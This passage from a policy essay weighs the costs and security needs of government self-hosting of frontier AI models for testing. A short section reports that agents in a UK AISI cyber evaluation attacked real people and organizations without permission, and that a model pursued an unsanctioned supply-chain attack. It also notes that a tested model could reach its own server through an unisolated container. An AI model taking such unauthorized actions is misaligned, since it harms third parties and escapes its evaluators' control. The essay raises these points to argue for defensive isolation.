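| One attempt at a time, at 100 tokens per second | 84 | 671 | $4,800 |

The figure in the second row is probably too low, since reading slows down as prompts get longer. The test would also barely fit in memory. In the simplest layout, where every GPU keeps a full copy of the cache, ten contexts of 200,000 tokens would use 442 GB of the roughly 540 GB that K3's weights leave free.

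Results for a smaller model on older chips give a similar total. SemiAnalysis measured 982 tokens per second per H200 for DeepSeek R1, counting both prompt and answer tokens and reusing no earlier computation. At that speed, a billion tokens take 283 GPU-hours, or 35 hours on one eight-GPU node. At the rental prices SemiAnalysis lists, $1.22 to $2.05 per GPU-hour, that would cost $345 to $580. The benchmark uses prompts of only 8,000 tokens, so an agent's longer contexts would make the run slower and more expensive.

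In every row, the computing costs less than one engineer's weekly pay. The larger expense is keeping the machine while people work out how to use it, since a B300 node costs about $41,000 a month whether or not anyone is using it.

Ten attempts may also be too few. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to 45 percent. Four successes in 40 attempts would narrow this range to between 3 and 24 percent, and the 40 attempts would cost about $3,300 under the first row's assumptions. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that allocates more of a test's computing to areas where the results are uncertain and stops testing where they are already precise.

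The token limit also matters. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is. If the team raised the limit to a billion tokens per attempt, the ten attempts would take six days and cost about $8,200. Case A could easily accommodate that, but it would take up all the time in a pre-release test that lasts less than a week.

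### The cost of protecting closed weights

A closed model's weights are among the developer's most valuable property, and anyone who stole them could remove the model's refusals and use it without limits.

Public serving software offers little protection by default. According to vLLM's *Security* page, nodes send traffic unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks. An API key, which works like a password, protects only some of the server's functions. Someone who can reach the server without the key could still run the model, pause it, or use a function meant for training to change its weights. vLLM also loads files from its cache folders without verifying them, so another user of a shared cluster who could write to those folders might be able to run code on the server.

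The standard remedies are to put the nodes on an isolated network, use a firewall to block every port that users don't need, and install a reverse proxy, a program that passes on only approved kinds of request. An experienced engineer could probably set this up in a week or two, but the agency would need machines that it doesn't share with anyone else.

During a hacking test, a model that is good at hacking could, in principle, find and attack the server running it. vLLM warns that the container for its built-in Python tool isn't cut off from the network by default, so code the model writes there may be able to reach the server's internal ports.

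In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and on October 1 it described security changes to its evaluation environment and the work that remained. A team with closed weights should therefore keep the test containers and the model server on separate machines, with only one narrow connection between them.

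Staff are harder to arrange than networks, partly because of residence and citizenship rules. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the two lower levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest usually requires ten, though not every job at the institute needs vetting. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that clearance rules can prevent experts without a long history in Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. An inference engineer who moved to London last year might therefore be able to fix a model on an ordinary cluster but not on a classified one. CAISSI hires only US citizens, and the AI Office's new posts are open only to EU citizens.

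Cases B and C already include one or two security engineers. If the agency keeps the weights after the first experiment, it will still need about that many, which would cost $350,000 to $700,000 a year. That figure is an inference, and it excludes the buildings and guards a developer might insist on.

A classified system also needs accreditation, a formal approval based on a security review. No published figure separates the cost of accreditation from the rest of a project's cost, even for the projects at Los Alamos and Microsoft. Unless the questions themselves are secret, the team can get its first result much sooner on a private unclassified cluster.

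### How much of the work AI agents could do

One objection to these estimates is that a small team could have AI agents do the porting, since agents now write most of the code at leading developers. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, about 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models.

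The effect on an engineer's time depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose there are 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and that checking each attempt takes half an hour. The engineer spends 50 hours checking and then does the failed tasks by hand:

*25 percent success: 50 + 75 × 3 = 275 hours*

*79 percent success: 50 + 21 × 3 = 113 hours*

Without agents, the work would take 300 hours. At a 25 percent success rate, the agents save only 8 percent of that time, compared with 62 percent at the higher rate. These figures somewhat understate the agents' value, because even a failed attempt may contain useful code.

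OpenAI's serving code is also probably harder to work on than anything in case A. Agents are likely to do better in case A, where the work is mostly installing existing software and reading error messages. In case C, the developer's reference activations would help a great deal, because an agent could compare its version with the original after every change and keep trying until the numbers match.

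Security limits the use of agents too. A commercial agent runs on its developer's servers, so a team can't use it on an isolated network, and a company is unlikely to let a competitor's agent read its serving code. The team could run an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro inside the network, but it would be weaker than the best closed models.

I would not cut the estimates much further for AI help, because the engineers in the 2026 cases presumably used coding agents already, so their reported times include some of the savings. But the estimates may become outdated quickly. OpenAI's overall success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 percent in March and had doubled by October. If AI's ability to write serving code improves at the same pace, case C could need far fewer engineers within a year, but agreements, hiring and clearances would take as long as they do now.

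### Whether a government should run the weights itself

Some people doubt that a government could do much with raw weights. Case C is a reason to share that doubt, because it could take more engineers than CAISI is likely to have and use most of a year's budget on a model that may be outdated by the time the team finishes. The objection is much weaker when the developer supplies working software, and it hardly applies to open models. It is therefore a good argument against a law or agreement that requires only "the weights", but a weak one against requiring a complete package.

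Another view is that a government can get the same results for less money if the developer hosts the model and gives testers the kind of deep access that Charnock and colleagues propose. The government would still need people to design and run experiments, but it wouldn't need inference engineers or GPU nodes.

The tests would often cost less as well. UK AISI estimates that ten full runs of The Last Ones with V4 Pro would cost about $12 at DeepSeek's advertised prices. DeepSeek's service is efficient because it handles thousands of users at once, which a single team can't match.

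Security is another reason to leave the weights where they are. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of risk from outside testing, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The framework covers companies and independent researchers, not government regulators, and Google supported the project. But a government copy would create the same risks in a second place, where the staff have less experience of protecting model weights.

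This position's main weakness is that it relies on deep access, which is still rare. Charnock and colleagues write that outside testers are often limited to prompts and answers, and that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient for large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. One such tool, the secure enclave, still requires all parties to be online at the same time. Developers would also need staff to build and supervise the access, and they may not have people to spare.

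Commercial incentives could improve this. One commenter on the 2026 essay *Model access for third-parties* expects AI companies to build safer fine-tuning interfaces because they will want to rely less on trusting their own employees. Giving outsiders similar access would then require few extra resources. The commenter distinguishes people who use a model to speed up their own work from people who study it, who need fine-tuning and access to its internals much more. Government testers mostly belong to the second group.

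Even if testers had perfect technical access, the developer could still see their questions, unless the interface hid them, and could withdraw the model or replace it with a newer version. Charnock and colleagues stress that testers need lasting access to one fixed version for others to repeat their results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers partly to keep unpublished questions from the developer. British officials reportedly lost access to American models temporarily because of a decision in Washington. These are the best reasons for a government to be able to run models itself.

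CAISI (2026) says its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, so officials may not have to reveal secret questions to a developer's ordinary staff. Pisonero Hernández says access to models became mandatory in the EU in August 2026 where the AI Office needs it. A developer there can't simply end the arrangement, but it may still decide how to provide access.

*NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026) reports on a project whose methods could eventually offer a technical compromise, letting an agency keep its questions secret while the developer keeps its weights. Until such methods work on the largest models, the agency and the developer each have to trust the other with something.

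Self-hosting makes a testing body less dependent on developers, but it doesn't protect the body from interference by its own government, and neither would more GPUs or engineers. In November 2026, ABC News reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office and that the center had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that officials could alter or suppress its findings.

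Building some capacity on open models is still well justified, because it costs little and the skills carry over. A team that has run K3 or V4 Pro knows which reference outputs to ask for and can recognize a faulty installation, including a developer-hosted one. For closed models, I think developer-hosted access is the better starting point when the developer permits fine-tuning and access to activations and keeps a fixed version available. A complete package on the government's own machines is worth the extra cost mainly when the questions must stay secret, when the experiment needs changes that the developer won't allow, or when the government can't count on keeping its access.
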